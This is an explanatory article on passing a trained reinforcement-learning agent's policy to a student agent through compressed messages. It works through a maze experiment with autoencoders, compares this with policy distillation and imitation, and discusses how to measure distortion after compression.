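# Passing a trained agent's behaviour to another agent through a compressed message

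## Teachers, students, policies and messages

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs, called agents, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. This often takes millions of steps for a single video game, so researchers have looked for ways to pass what one agent has learned to another. One way is to use a neural network to compress the knowledge of a trained agent, the teacher, into a short string of numbers or symbols. A second agent, the student, has learned to read such strings and acts on what it receives, without access to the teacher's internal workings. Most experiments so far use mazes, grid games and simulated control tasks, while the newest connect language models.

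### A corridor with three cells

For example, an agent might move through a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with walls all round and a goal in C. The agent's *state* is the cell it stands in, and its *actions* are left and right. The *rewards* are those that *A framework for the emergence and analysis of language* (Wieczorek, Tchumatchenko and colleagues, 2024) uses for its mazes: −0.1 for an ordinary step, −0.5 for walking into a wall, and 2 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode.

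A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The best policy here is to go right, with probability 1, in both A and B. *Q-values* are the agent's estimates of the total future reward for each action in each state, on the assumption that it acts as well as possible afterwards. They obey the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the state the action leads to, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. With γ = 0.99, going right from B is worth 2. Going right from A is worth −0.1 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.88. Going left from A means hitting the wall and standing in A again, which comes to −0.5 + 0.99 × 1.88 = 1.36. The full table has four entries:

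| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.36 | 1.88 |
| B | 1.76 | 2.00 |

An agent that holds this table behaves perfectly by picking the larger number in each row. Besides this policy, the table also gives the loss from a mistake, which is 0.52 in A and 0.24 in B. Someone who only wanted to reproduce the behaviour could leave out the numbers and send "right, right".

Larger tasks have too many states to list, so a neural network computes the Q-values instead. The network's adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. The deep Q-network (DQN) that learned to play Atari games in the mid-2010s has about 1.7 million of them.

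### Encoders, decoders and the bottleneck

The usual tool for making a short message is the *autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The *encoder* f turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into a much shorter list z of k numbers. The *decoder* g turns z back into a list of n numbers. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the *reconstruction loss*, the distance between x and g(f(x)). The short list z is called the *bottleneck* because its size limits how much information about x can reach the decoder. If the two networks are separated and z is given to a student, z serves as a message.

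This works only if the inputs have something in common. Suppose a thousand corridors differ only in length and in which end holds the goal. Their Q-tables contain many different numbers, but length and goal position determine every entry, so a code of two numbers could in principle represent any of the tables. The network that decodes the message holds the rest of the information, which is what corridors are like. If the same pair of networks is given a maze with a fork, two numbers may not be enough. In the mazes of Wieczorek and colleagues, which have sixteen cells and four actions, the encoder compresses 64 Q-values into a message of five numbers.

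### Other ways to acquire a behaviour

The simplest alternative is to copy the teacher's weights. This requires full access to the teacher and a student with the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers, inputs and outputs). The student needs no training, but the message has to include every weight, and most of them may be unnecessary. In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) observe that many different weight settings produce practically the same behaviour. In simulated control tasks, they compressed the description of standard policy networks by up to five orders of magnitude and kept most of the range of behaviours. The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how much information the message needs to carry.

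*Policy distillation* trains the student on the teacher's outputs instead of copying its weights. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) let a trained DQN play an Atari game, stored the screen images with the Q-values it computed for every action, and trained a new network on these pairs. Students with a fifteenth of the teacher's parameters matched it on average over ten games. The training target made a large difference. On Breakout, a student trained to reproduce the Q-values using squared error reached 34% of its teacher's score, while a student of the same size reached 95% when the researchers first converted the Q-values into sharply peaked action probabilities. This is because the choice between two actions can depend on a small difference between two large Q-values, even in the corridor, and squared error gives that difference little weight.

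Distillation needs a teacher that someone can run and query, though its weights may stay hidden. In early experiments, each student learned from 500 hours of teacher play, or about 27 million states at fifteen decisions a second, which was less than half of what the teacher had needed. Many variants have followed, and *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) warns that subtle differences between them can change the outcome drastically. The method is still used where hardware is limited. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) applies it to shrink a trained Q-network for the equipment that links phones to a mobile network.

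A student can also learn from *demonstrations*, recordings of what an expert did. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, distinguish pure imitation, where the student gets no rewards of its own, from methods that add the student's own practice and so allow it to outperform the expert. The student needs only the record of states and actions, so the teacher can be a person and need not be available during training. This record contains less information than distillation uses. It would show "right" in both A and B, but not which mistake is worse. It also covers only the states the expert visited, so a student that reaches any other state has nothing to copy.

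In *action advice*, the teacher suggests actions while the student learns. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, let the teacher watch the student and suggest an action in a limited number of states. Their only requirement is that both agents have the same set of actions; the agents may perceive the world differently and use different learning algorithms. Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020), in *Agents Teaching Agents*, require as part of their definition of an instruction that the teacher be able to devise it without detailed knowledge of the student's internals.

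Since advice is limited, the teacher has to choose when to give it. One rule that Torrey and Taylor tested is to advise where the gap between the best and the worst Q-value is large, which in the corridor means giving a single piece of advice in A. Timing made a difference in experiments by İlhan and colleagues, which allowed 25,000 pieces of advice in five million steps, or 0.5%. In the game Q\*bert, students that used all their advice at the very start ended with a lower average score (2,278) than students with no advice (3,155). Students that asked when they were unsure, and kept reusing the answers, reached 3,814.

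Advice can also hold a student back. Reid (2020), in *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*, penalised the student for every action that the teacher would not have chosen. The student, a hunter chasing prey on a grid, at first improved much faster than an untaught learner but levelled off at a lower performance, probably because the teacher kept penalising actions that were better than its own.

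With a learned message, the encoder needs the teacher's knowledge in some explicit form, such as the complete Q-table, but the student receives only the code. Nearly all the work comes beforehand, since the encoder and student must both train on many tasks before the code is usable. Wieczorek and colleagues used 225 maze tasks, each with its own teacher. After this training, the encoder can send the solution to a maze as five numbers, compared with 64 for the Q-table and 754 for the teacher's weights. Someone still has to train a teacher for every new maze, so the message saves the student's practice but not the teacher's.

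### Why accept so narrow a channel

One reason to use messages instead of ordinary distillation is that the teacher and student may differ. Distillation normally compares the two agents' probabilities action by action, which makes no sense if their actions differ. *Mutual Information Based Knowledge Transfer Under State-Action Dimension Mismatch* (Wan, Gangwani and Peng, 2020) gives the example of a four-legged robot with 97 state variables and 10 joint torques, whose skill might help a six-legged robot with 139 state variables and 16 torques. Its method feeds a translated version of the student's state through the teacher's network and mixes the teacher's internal layers into the student's, so the whole teacher must be available during training. A student that reads messages needs only a few extra inputs, which raise its parameter count from 754 to 804 in the maze study. However, the student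 still has to learn what the messages mean for its own actions. For example, a walking robot can't use Q-values for four compass directions unless training has taught it how they relate to its leg movements.

The link between the agents may have limited bandwidth. Pase, Gündüz and Zorzi (2022), in *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits*, study a sender that keeps learning while it transmits and may never get the chance to send the whole policy. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) lists many methods designed for limited bandwidth, some of which use only one binary symbol per message.

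Another goal is a single student that can do many tasks, which distillation can achieve up to a point. Rusu and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games, and it reached 89% of the teachers' performance on average, ranging from 32% on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest. But those ten games are fixed in its weights, each with its own output layer, and the network would need more training to play an eleventh. A student that takes the task from the message can attempt a task it was not trained on, if the code generalises.

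Some researchers are more interested in the code than in the transfer. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) was an early demonstration that agents with partial views of a situation can invent their own protocol over a limited channel. Wieczorek and colleagues come from neuroscience and want to know how private experience turns into a signal that others can use. A small message helps with this because researchers can plot five numbers and look at how they are arranged.

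### What a message can be about

The word "message" has at least three meanings in this literature. In the first, a message carries a whole policy. The maze messages are of this type because the student receives one code and uses it in every cell until the episode ends. The codes of Tenedini and colleagues are also of this type because their decoder turns a few numbers into a complete set of policy weights.

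A message may instead name the action for one situation. Pase and colleagues describe a website owner who sees each visitor and a remote controller who places the advertisements but cannot see the visitors. The controller does not need a policy, because it only has to be told which advertisement to show in each round. According to *Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022), log₂ K bits are enough to name one of K options exactly. The interesting cases are those where the channel carries fewer bits. Torrey and Taylor's advice also names the action for one situation, but their student can see the state and is meant to need the teacher less over time.

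A message may instead supply an observation that the receiver lacks. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021), three agents in a grid must all reach a green cell, but each sees only its surroundings. Each agent runs its view through an autoencoder and broadcasts the code. An agent that has spotted the green cell can help the others find it, but the code contains nothing about how to walk there, so the receiver has to rely on its own skill.

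Real messages often combine a report on the sender's situation with part of its policy. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025), two agents on a grid divided two goals between them, using either a one-bit signal whose meaning they had to invent or a compressed summary of the path the sender expected to take. The summary, which contains both kinds of information, did better than the signal as the grid grew. For language-model agents, *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) proposes messages with separate fields for the action taken or requested, the evidence behind it, and the result.

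Evidence about compressed messages comes from all three kinds, and a result for one may not hold for another. A wrong action affects one step and the next message can correct it, but a flaw in a compressed policy stays with the student for the whole episode and may appear only in a cell the student rarely enters. An observation can arrive intact and still be useless to a receiver that does not know what to do with it. Even a faithful message, one whose content matches what the teacher knows about the current task, has to meet a different standard depending on its kind.

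Experiments have given conflicting results on whether to train the code only for reconstruction. Lin and colleagues, who sent observations, found that reconstruction training alone beat several methods that shaped the messages by reward. Wieczorek and colleagues, who sent Q-tables, found that students did significantly worse with codes trained only for reconstruction than with codes also trained for the student's success. The two studies differ in much more than the content of the message, notably in whether the receiver already has a competent policy of its own, so the comparison doesn't show why the results conflict. Still, the conflict is reason enough to retest a training method before using it with a different kind of message.

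## How five numbers can carry a maze solution

The maze experiment by Wieczorek and colleagues is small enough that we can follow a solution number by number, from the teacher's Q-values to the student's moves. The team trained the encoder on the same 225 tasks both with and without regard to the student's success, so the experiment shows what information a message carries under each kind of training.

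### The mazes

Each maze is a four-by-four grid of cells with a wall around it. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and moves one cell at a time, right, up, left or down. The training mazes have at most one *wall cell*, a cell inside the grid that the agent cannot enter, and the goal can be any free cell other than the start. The empty maze therefore gives 15 tasks, and each of the 15 mazes with a wall cell gives 14, for a total of 225 training tasks. The test mazes have two wall cells. Of the 105 ways to place them, four seal off a corner. The other 101 mazes have 13 possible goals each, which gives 1,313 test tasks.

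Suppose the cell to the right of the start is a wall and the goal is in the bottom right corner. In an empty maze, the agent would take three steps to the right. With the wall, a shortest route takes five steps, going up, right, right, down and right.

Two coordinates for the wall cell and two for the goal are enough to specify a training maze. A message of five numbers can therefore fully describe any of these mazes, provided that an agreed value stands for "no wall cell". The test mazes take six coordinates, so a plain list of coordinates would not fit.

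### From Q-values to a message

Each task has its own teacher, a small network with two inputs (the coordinates of a cell) and four outputs (the Q-values of the four moves). It learns by *deep Q-learning*. After every step, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Training uses every distinct move the teacher has tried and counts recent moves more heavily.

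After training, the researchers ran the teacher on each cell and collected its outputs in a table of 16 × 4 = 64 Q-values. An agent can never stand in a wall cell, so they set its four entries to zero.

A *sparse autoencoder*, an autoencoder whose training also keeps the code small, then compresses the table. Its encoder treats the table as a four-by-four image with four values at each point. Two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the grid, detect patterns among neighbouring cells, and a final layer combines these into the message m of five numbers. The decoder reverses the process to produce a reconstructed table Q′. All the tasks share one autoencoder and one student.

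The student is the same kind of network as the teacher, with five more inputs. At each step it receives only its coordinates and the message, so it can't see the wall cell or the goal. A *softmax* function turns its four outputs into probabilities by raising e to the power of each output and dividing each result by the sum of all four. The student then draws its move according to these probabilities.

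In the example, only the coordinates change from step to step. A student that has learned the code should favour going up in the start cell and right in the cell above it. The message works more like a setting that selects one of the many policies the student's network can produce than like a list of moves.

The student never receives the reconstructed table. The decoder's output is used only to calculate a loss during training, and the researchers could delete the decoder afterwards without affecting the student. A small reconstruction error therefore shows that the decoder, with roughly 2,800 parameters, can recover the teacher's Q-values from the five-number message, but does not show whether a student with 804 parameters can use that message to navigate the maze.

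The message is about a thirteenth the size of the table and a 150th the size of the teacher's network. The second ratio exaggerates the compression, because the teacher's network is much larger than the table it produces. A table would have been enough for mazes this small, but Wieczorek and colleagues used a network so that the method could extend to larger tasks. Neither ratio includes the autoencoder's 5,247 parameters, a little under half of which are in the encoder.

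### What each part of the loss does

Without student feedback, the autoencoder's loss has two parts:

L = (1 − κ) · ‖Q′ − Q‖₂ + κ · ‖m‖₁

The first is the reconstruction loss, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the 64 original Q-values and their reconstructions. All entries count equally, whether or not the student will need them. Training therefore favours messages that capture whatever accounts for the largest numerical differences between tables.

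The second part is the sparsity loss, the sum of the absolute values of the five numbers. It pushes the message towards small numbers and, where possible, zeros. A constant κ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two parts. The team added the sparsity loss by analogy with natural language, where speakers tend to use as little effort as they can.

The preprint, *A framework for the emergence and analysis of language in social learning* (Wieczorek, Tchumatchenko and colleagues, 2023), instead gives the penalty as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which shrinks the message as a whole without favouring zeros in individual places. Both versions report the same variance figures, so the change looks like a corrected description rather than a new experiment.

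Student feedback adds a third part, multiplied by a constant ζ:

L(goal finding) = (1 − λ) · (1 − P)⁴ + λ · ‖Q(student)‖₂ / 8

P is the probability that the student has reached the goal after k steps, where k is the length of the shortest path. The researchers can calculate it without running the student through the maze, because the student's outputs give the probability of every move in every cell and the map shows where each move leads. From these they work out the probability of each position after one step, two steps and so on. Since the student cannot leave the goal, P is the probability of being there after step k. If a student in the three-cell corridor goes right with probability 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B, P after two steps is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and (1 − P)⁴ is about 0.006.

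Under this training target, a single wasted step counts as failure, while the final evaluation allows up to twice the length of the shortest path. In the example, the student has to arrive in exactly five steps during training but may take up to ten in the evaluation.

Raising the loss to the fourth power makes training favour a code that works fairly well for every maze over one that is perfect for most and useless for a few. Suppose one student always solves nine mazes out of ten and never solves the tenth, while another solves each of the ten with probability 0.9. With a plain loss of 1 − P, both students have a total loss of 1. With the fourth power, the first student's total is still 1, but the second's is only 0.001. Wieczorek and colleagues chose the exponent to keep training from settling into a state where a few mazes are never solved.

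The last term keeps the student's outputs small (8 is the square root of 64, the number of outputs over all cells). But the student also needs large gaps between its outputs, because softmax only gives a move a high probability if its output is well above the others. The teacher's Q-values are too close together for that. In the corridor, softmax would turn the correct table into a 63% chance of going right in A and 56% in B, so a student that reproduced the table exactly would reach the goal in two steps only 35% of the time. The student has to widen these gaps, so its outputs are better understood as scores for the four moves than as estimates of future reward.

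Walch (2025), in *TobiasJWieczorek DATASET Readme*, describes the team's public code and data. The code sets κ to about 0.18, λ to 0.002 and ζ to 5. It also compares each teacher's table with the exact solution, which is easy to compute for sixteen cells. If a teacher is still too far off after three attempts, the code uses the exact table instead, so the experiment tests compression with nearly perfect teachers.

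Feedback here means calculating how a small change in each of the five numbers would raise or lower P, then adjusting the encoder accordingly. This calculation is possible because P follows from the student's outputs by ordinary arithmetic. Without feedback, the researchers first trained the autoencoder by itself, then froze it and trained a student to read its code. The teachers are the same in both versions.

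### What the messages contain

Wieczorek and colleagues used *principal component analysis* to plot the messages along the two directions in which they varied most. Without feedback, the messages formed a separate cluster for each position of the wall cell. Within each cluster, they were ordered by goal.

The team then measured how strongly the wall and the goal shape the message. They sorted the 210 messages for mazes with a wall cell into groups, first by wall position and then by goal location. The total variation splits into variation within groups and variation between the group averages. β is the share between the group averages, and it is close to 1 if messages in the same group are nearly identical and the groups are far apart.

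| Training | Grouped by | Within groups | Between groups | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | Wall position | 2.88 | 20.18 | 0.875 |
| Without feedback | Goal location | 19.99 | 3.07 | 0.133 |
| With feedback | Wall position | 20.06 | 38.07 | 0.655 |
| With feedback | Goal location | 38.26 | 19.87 | 0.342 |

Without feedback, the wall position accounts for most of the variation, although the goal's location would presumably be more useful to an agent looking for the goal. According to Wieczorek and colleagues, this is because distinguishing the mazes first, and then the goals within each maze, is the most efficient way to reconstruct the tables.

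The zeros in the wall cell probably contribute a lot to this. With the rewards used here, most Q-values of free cells lie between 1 and 2, and each step away from the goal lowers them by about 0.12. If the wall moves to another cell, the four zeros move too, so eight entries change by more than 1 in most cases. If the goal moves to a neighbouring cell, nearly all the entries change, but only by about 0.12. Measured by the reconstruction loss, moving the wall is a change of about 4 and moving the goal a change of about 1. An encoder with little capacity therefore reduces the loss most by encoding the wall's position first. But the student needs the wall cell's four entries least, because it can never stand there.

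With feedback, the clusters gave way to a more continuous arrangement, and the messages split clearly by whether the student's first move was right or up. Messages for different goals overlapped in the middle, where two routes were equally good and confusing them did little harm. The share of variation between goal locations rose from 0.133 to 0.342, while the share between wall positions fell from 0.875 to 0.655.

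The team concludes that feedback moves the code away from labelling mazes and towards describing the policy. The plots support this, but wall position still accounts for more of the variation than the goal does, and the variation between wall positions nearly doubled, from 20.18 to 38.07. The messages spread out overall, and the variation between goals grew fastest, to more than six times its earlier value, but feedback did not remove information about the wall to make room for the goal. Some of the information about walls is also information about the policy, since in the example the wall is the only reason to go up first.

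The two shares in the table add up to almost exactly 1 in both versions. A message is therefore close to a sum of one contribution from the wall position and another from the goal location, with little that depends on the particular combination of the two. Such a code is easy for a small network to read. But the correct move often depends on the combination (a wall to the right only matters if the goal lies beyond it), so the student has to work out their combined effect itself.

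For a single maze, the code with feedback is even simpler. In the maze that the team plotted, one direction accounted for more than 80% of the variation between messages. The messages for different goals were arranged like a stretched or tilted map of the maze, so neighbouring goals had similar messages.

The clusters without feedback depend on the network's design. The clear grouping by wall position did not appear when the researchers used purely linear layers or replaced the encoder with a standard linear compression method. The shift towards the policy under feedback was more robust and also appeared in a linear autoencoder and with other plotting methods.

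### Better reconstruction from larger messages

Feedback also made the decoder's reconstructions more accurate, even though training now had an additional goal to satisfy. The messages became less sparse, which here means that the sum of their numbers' absolute values was larger. This can happen because fewer of the numbers are near zero or because all of them have grown.

These two changes are related. The sparsity loss pulls all messages towards zero and therefore towards each other. The decoder then has to turn small differences between messages into large differences between tables, and a network of limited size will get some of these wrong. The goal-finding loss pushes messages apart, because a student can act differently in two mazes only if it can distinguish their messages. This also makes the decoder's task easier. The rise in total variation from about 23 to 58 is consistent with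 this explanation.

Feedback doesn't necessarily improve everything at once. Training without feedback tries to minimise the weighted sum of the reconstruction and sparsity losses. If it finds the minimum, no other training method can achieve a lower sum, but another method can lower one loss by raising the other. Wieczorek and colleagues report that the combined loss was similar in both versions.

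They suggest instead that reconstruction benefits from features that are useful to the student. Both effects may be at work. Training an autoencoder without feedback but with a smaller κ could separate them. If its reconstructions were just as accurate, the size of the messages would be a sufficient explanation.

The size of the messages also makes it harder to interpret the result on *topographic similarity*, the tendency of similar tasks to have similar messages. For all pairs of tasks, the researchers compared the distance between the messages with the distance between the tasks, and fitted a straight line. The slope was positive in both versions and steeper with feedback, and they take the steeper slope as a sign of a more orderly code. But doubling every number in every message would double the slope without making the code more orderly. One of their two measures of task distance also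 gives a shift of the goal four times the weight of an equal shift of the wall, which favours any code that emphasises goals. The positive slopes are good evidence that both codes preserve similarity, but the difference between them is weaker evidence that feedback makes the code more orderly. Comparing correlations would be fairer because they do not depend on scale.

### How much information survives each stage

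The team also used *Shannon entropy* to try to measure how much information is left at each stage. Entropy is zero if all cases fall into the same category and highest if they are spread evenly over many. With 225 equally likely tasks, the maximum is log₂ 225, or about 7.8 bits.

Messages consist of continuous numbers with no natural categories, so the researchers created categories to calculate entropy. They reduced the data at each stage to its first two principal components, scaled the points to fit a square and divided the square into a grid of bins. They then calculated the entropy from the number of points in each bin, and repeated this with different bin sizes. The teachers' tables had the highest entropy, followed by the messages and then the student's outputs. Messages made with feedback had higher entropy than those made without it.

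This order is expected, because neither the encoder nor the student can add information about the task that its input lacks. However, the method measures how the points are spread over a plane, which is not quite the same as how much a student could learn from them. Two messages in the same bin count as identical even if the student can easily tell them apart, and any difference that shows up only in the third, fourth or fifth component is lost.

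The comparison between the two codes has a similar weakness. Tightly clustered points fill fewer bins than points spread evenly over the same area, so the code without feedback would have lower entropy even if every message in it were still unique. The higher entropy with feedback may therefore be just another measure of the clusters dissolving, which makes it weak independent evidence that more information got through.

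In another run, the researchers removed the reconstruction loss and trained the encoder only for sparsity and the student's success. The entropy of both the messages and the student's outputs fell significantly, and the two entropies no longer differed significantly. Apparently the messages now contained little beyond what the student used to choose its moves. With the reconstruction loss, they also contain details of the teacher's table that this student does not act on.

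Feedback without reconstruction produced less informative messages than the two together, so the richer messages come from the combination, not from feedback alone. A student that only has to reach the goal doesn't need the extra information, but someone who wants to recover the teacher's Q-values, for example to see how bad a mistake would be, does.

### Does a useful message need the receiver's input?

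Wieczorek and colleagues conclude from their results that, in general, an accurate representation in the message space "requires bi-directional input". In a statement from the University of Bonn, Tchumatchenko says that "both the sender and the receiver must work together" to make the information clear, precise and useful. Some of the premises behind this conclusion are better supported than others.

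The paper starts from the premise that even lossless transmission of the teacher's knowledge is insufficient for competent behaviour. The experiment does not test this, because none of the students received a lossless message. The code without feedback had the larger reconstruction error, so the students that did worse also had less accurate information about the teacher's table. A direct test would give a student all 64 Q-values and check whether it still fell short. The experiment does support the narrower claim that when an encoder has to leave something out, the numerical distance between tables is a poor guide to what the student can do without.

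The next premise, that feedback improves the student's results, has better support. Students did significantly worse on average with codes made without feedback, both on the training tasks and on new ones. With feedback, they clearly outperformed a random walker that never bumps into walls, for all seven sets of training goals. This held in the familiar mazes and, for the same goals, in the new mazes with two wall cells, although success rates were lower there. Goals that the student had never trained on were much harder. Each result is an average over only five separately trained codes, but the differences were large compared with the variation between codes.

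However, this shows only that feedback helps, not that a useful message requires it. The team reports that students who learned to read a frozen code made without their feedback performed well on many tasks and could handle some new ones.

It is also uncertain whether the improvement comes from the receiver. Unlike the reconstruction loss, the goal-finding loss reflects both the purpose of the task, which is to reach the goal quickly, and the properties of one particular student network. An experiment could separate these two influences by turning the decoder's reconstructed table into action probabilities, calculating how often an agent with those probabilities would reach the goal, and training the encoder on the result. The encoder would then learn which errors matter without input from any student.

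Two results suggest that this would achieve at least part of the improvement. In the Atari experiments of Rusu and colleagues, a better training target alone brought a student close to its teacher's score on Breakout, even though the student had no influence on the target. In the maze experiment, new students that had no part in making the code also did better when it was made with feedback. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the task that any student could use, rather than from a fit between one encoder and one student.

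The word "bi-directional" can mislead, because the student sends no messages. During training, a calculation adjusts the encoder based on how well the student does. After that, the encoder stays fixed and information flows only from teacher to student. In the University of Bonn statement, Wieczorek says that the teacher "changed his language" in response to feedback, but the teachers had finished learning before the encoder's training began. If the result carries over to other systems, it is about designing a code with its users in mind, and it provides no evidence that the two sides have to keep communicating once the code exists.

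Feedback is unusually easy to get in this experiment because the maze has only sixteen cells, so the designers can calculate P exactly. To do this, they need a complete map of the maze and access to the student's network. In a larger or unfamiliar environment, they would have to estimate the student's success from trial runs, which is slower and noisier, and the encoder might learn much less from the estimates.

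The narrow channel may matter too. With only five numbers, the encoder must choose between details of the table and directions for the student, and feedback improves that choice. A longer message might have room for both, in which case feedback might add little. Wieczorek and colleagues describe the relation between channel size and the structure of the code as an open question.

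## What counts as the same behaviour after compression

A compressed policy is rarely identical to the original, so researchers need a measure of how far the two differ, called *distortion*. The maze experiment used two such measures, one based on Q-values and one on the student's success, and they led to different codes. Researchers must choose a measure before they can use rate-distortion theory to calculate how many bits a given distortion requires.

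### Five measures, from weights to reward

The most literal comparison, between the weights of the two networks, is a poor one because two units in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the output. The maze teachers have hidden layers of 10, 20 and 20 units, so the same network can be arranged in more than 10⁴³ ways. A distance between weights would treat nearly all of these arrangements as different policies.

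Comparing Q-values avoids this problem but has another. Suppose the three-cell corridor has one more cell, Z, to the left of A, so that an agent in A can step away from the goal without hitting a wall. The rewards and discount factor are unchanged, so going right from A, two steps from the goal, is still worth 1.88. Going left leads to Z, where the best move is worth 1.76, so going left is worth −0.1 + 0.99 × 1.76 = 1.64.

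The gap between the two values is about 0.24. If compression lowers the first by 0.12 and raises the second by 0.12, they become 1.760 and 1.764, and a student that picks the larger value now goes left. At Z it correctly goes right, which takes it back to A, where it goes left again, and it repeats this loop until time runs out. Adding 0.5 to every Q-value doesn't change this student's choices, because the order of the actions stays the same. A student that samples its moves with softmax would also behave as before, since softmax depends only on the differences between values.

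The table compares the two errors for a student that starts in Z and has at most 20 steps.

| Measure | 0.5 added to all six Q-values | Errors of 0.12 in opposite directions in A |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values (square root of summed squared errors) | 1.22 | 0.17 |
| Actions (states with the wrong choice) | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Visited states | Z, A, B and the goal | Z and A only |
| Total reward, undiscounted | 1.8 | −2.0 |

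By the Q-value measure, the harmless error is seven times as large as the one that ruins the policy.

Comparing actions works here, but it can be too strict elsewhere. In an open grid, an agent that goes up and then right reaches the opposite corner just as quickly as one that goes right and then up, although they disagree at the first step. In *Agent Embeddings*, Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2018) found something similar in Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. On a reference set of 10,000 states, the outputs of ten good networks differed more than those of ten bad ones. Their explanation is that the order of the pushes may matter less than the overall mix, since left, right, left, right keeps the pole up about as well as right, left, right, left.

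A measure based on visited states allows for such differences to some extent. The *state occupancy* of a policy is the share of an episode that it spends in each state on average:

d(s) = (1 / (T + 1)) · Σ Pr(sₜ = s)

The sum runs over all time steps t from 0 to T. In the corridor, the intact policy spends a quarter of its short episode in each of the four cells, while the damaged policy splits its time about equally between Z and A. A policy's occupancy does not depend on what it would do in states it never reaches.

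Reward is the coarsest of the five measures. Two equally long routes count as the same even if they share no cells between the start and the goal. Reward also depends on the task, so two policies that earn the same reward for reaching a goal may earn very different rewards for speed.

If two agents match exactly on one item in this list, they match on every later item, so identical weights give identical Q-values, actions, visited states and rewards. But agents that are close on one item may not be close on the next, as the corridor example shows for Q-values and actions. Two policies can also choose nearly the same actions and still end up in different states, which is the main difficulty with the methods that follow.

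### From weights to codes and back

The early attempts to compress whole policies with an autoencoder compared weights. Chang and colleagues trained 74,000 small Cart-Pole networks, each with 212 weights, and compressed the weights to 32 numbers with a *variational autoencoder*, which maps each network to a range of possible codes so that new codes can be drawn at random. Each trial lasted at most 200 steps, and an agent that pushed at random lasted 22. After the autoencoder had trained on all the networks, the new ones it generated lasted 137 steps on average. Training it only on the best group, whose members averaged 185 steps, lowered the generated networks' average to 116.

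The method failed on a larger network. Chang and colleagues collected 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits, each with 21,840 weights and an accuracy above 95%. None of the networks generated from their codes exceeded 30% accuracy. The team believes this is because weights, unlike sound recordings, do not tolerate small amounts of noise.

Tenedini and colleagues kept weights as the input and output of the autoencoder but scored the result on actions. Their method has three steps:

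1. Generate thousands of policy networks with random weights and keep the most unusual ones. A policy counts as unusual if its actions, compared over about 3,000 states, differ strongly from those of its 15 nearest neighbours.
2. Train an autoencoder on the weights of these policies, with a code of between one and 16 numbers.
3. Freeze the decoder. When someone specifies a task, search among the codes for one whose decoded policy earns a high reward.

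The loss in the second step is the average squared difference in action:

L = (1 / NM) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖πᵢ(sⱼ) − π̂ᵢ(sⱼ)‖²

Here πᵢ is one of N original policies, π̂ᵢ is its reconstruction, and sⱼ is one of M states. The decoder can produce any weights that lead to the same actions, so rearranged copies of a network no longer count as different. The loss does not include reward. The original policies are untrained, so they are not teachers in the usual sense, although the same autoencoder could in principle compress a trained policy.

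The highest compression was 121,801 to 1, in Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Tenedini and colleagues put the best ratio of earlier methods, which compared weights, at 19 to 1. But the new figure depends heavily on the size of the original network. The state in Mountain Car is two numbers, the car's position and speed, and the smallest network in the same experiments had 17 parameters. Compressing that network to one number would give a ratio of only 17 to 1, even if the car moved in exactly the same way.

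The ratio also leaves out the decoder. Its last layer needs about 3.2 million parameters to turn 25 values into 121,801 weights, and a receiver would need all of those parameters to decode the single number. As with the mazes, many messages can share this overhead.

### What "performance recovery" measures

Tenedini and colleagues report their results as *performance recovery*, which sounds like a test of how well a policy survives compression. Their appendix defines it differently:

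recovery = (best decoded − worst in dataset) / (best in dataset − worst in dataset)

All three quantities are rewards on a given task. To find the best decoded policy, the researchers sampled codes from a grid, or at random if the code had more than three numbers, and ran every policy decoded from them. A recovery of 1 therefore means that at least one sampled code decodes to a policy as good as the best one in the dataset. It does not mean that the encoder maps the best policy in the dataset to that code, or that encoding and decoding preserve any particular policy.

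The results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, show the effect of the code's size:

| Task | 5 numbers | 8 numbers | 16 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run forward | 1.63 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Run backward | 1.27 | 1.52 | 1.72 |
| Front flip | 0.54 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| Back flip | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.23 |

With a five-number code, the decoded policy that was best at front flips recovered only about half the distance between the worst and best policies in the dataset. With 16 numbers, the best decoded policy outperformed the best one in the dataset. The experiment used 10,000 codes at each size, so the improvement isn't due to more attempts. However, the uncertainty is considerable. Over ten repetitions, the 95% interval for front-flip recovery was 0.29 to 0.86 with five numbers and 0.80 to 1.63 with 16. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, recovery showed no clear trend with code size, and one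 average of 3.83 had an interval from 0.64 to 9.32.

Values above 1 are desirable in a search for new skills but ambiguous as a measure of copying. A faithful copy of the best policy in the dataset would score 1, so a decoded policy that scores much higher is not a copy of any policy in the dataset.

An encoder might also cover the full range of behaviours while assigning policies the wrong codes. Suppose a dataset contains one policy that runs forward and one that runs backward, and the decoder can produce both. Recovery would be 1 on both tasks even if the encoder gave each policy the other's code. The action-based loss discourages this by comparing every policy with its own reconstruction, but recovery does not measure whether it succeeded.

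### Rare behaviours disappear first

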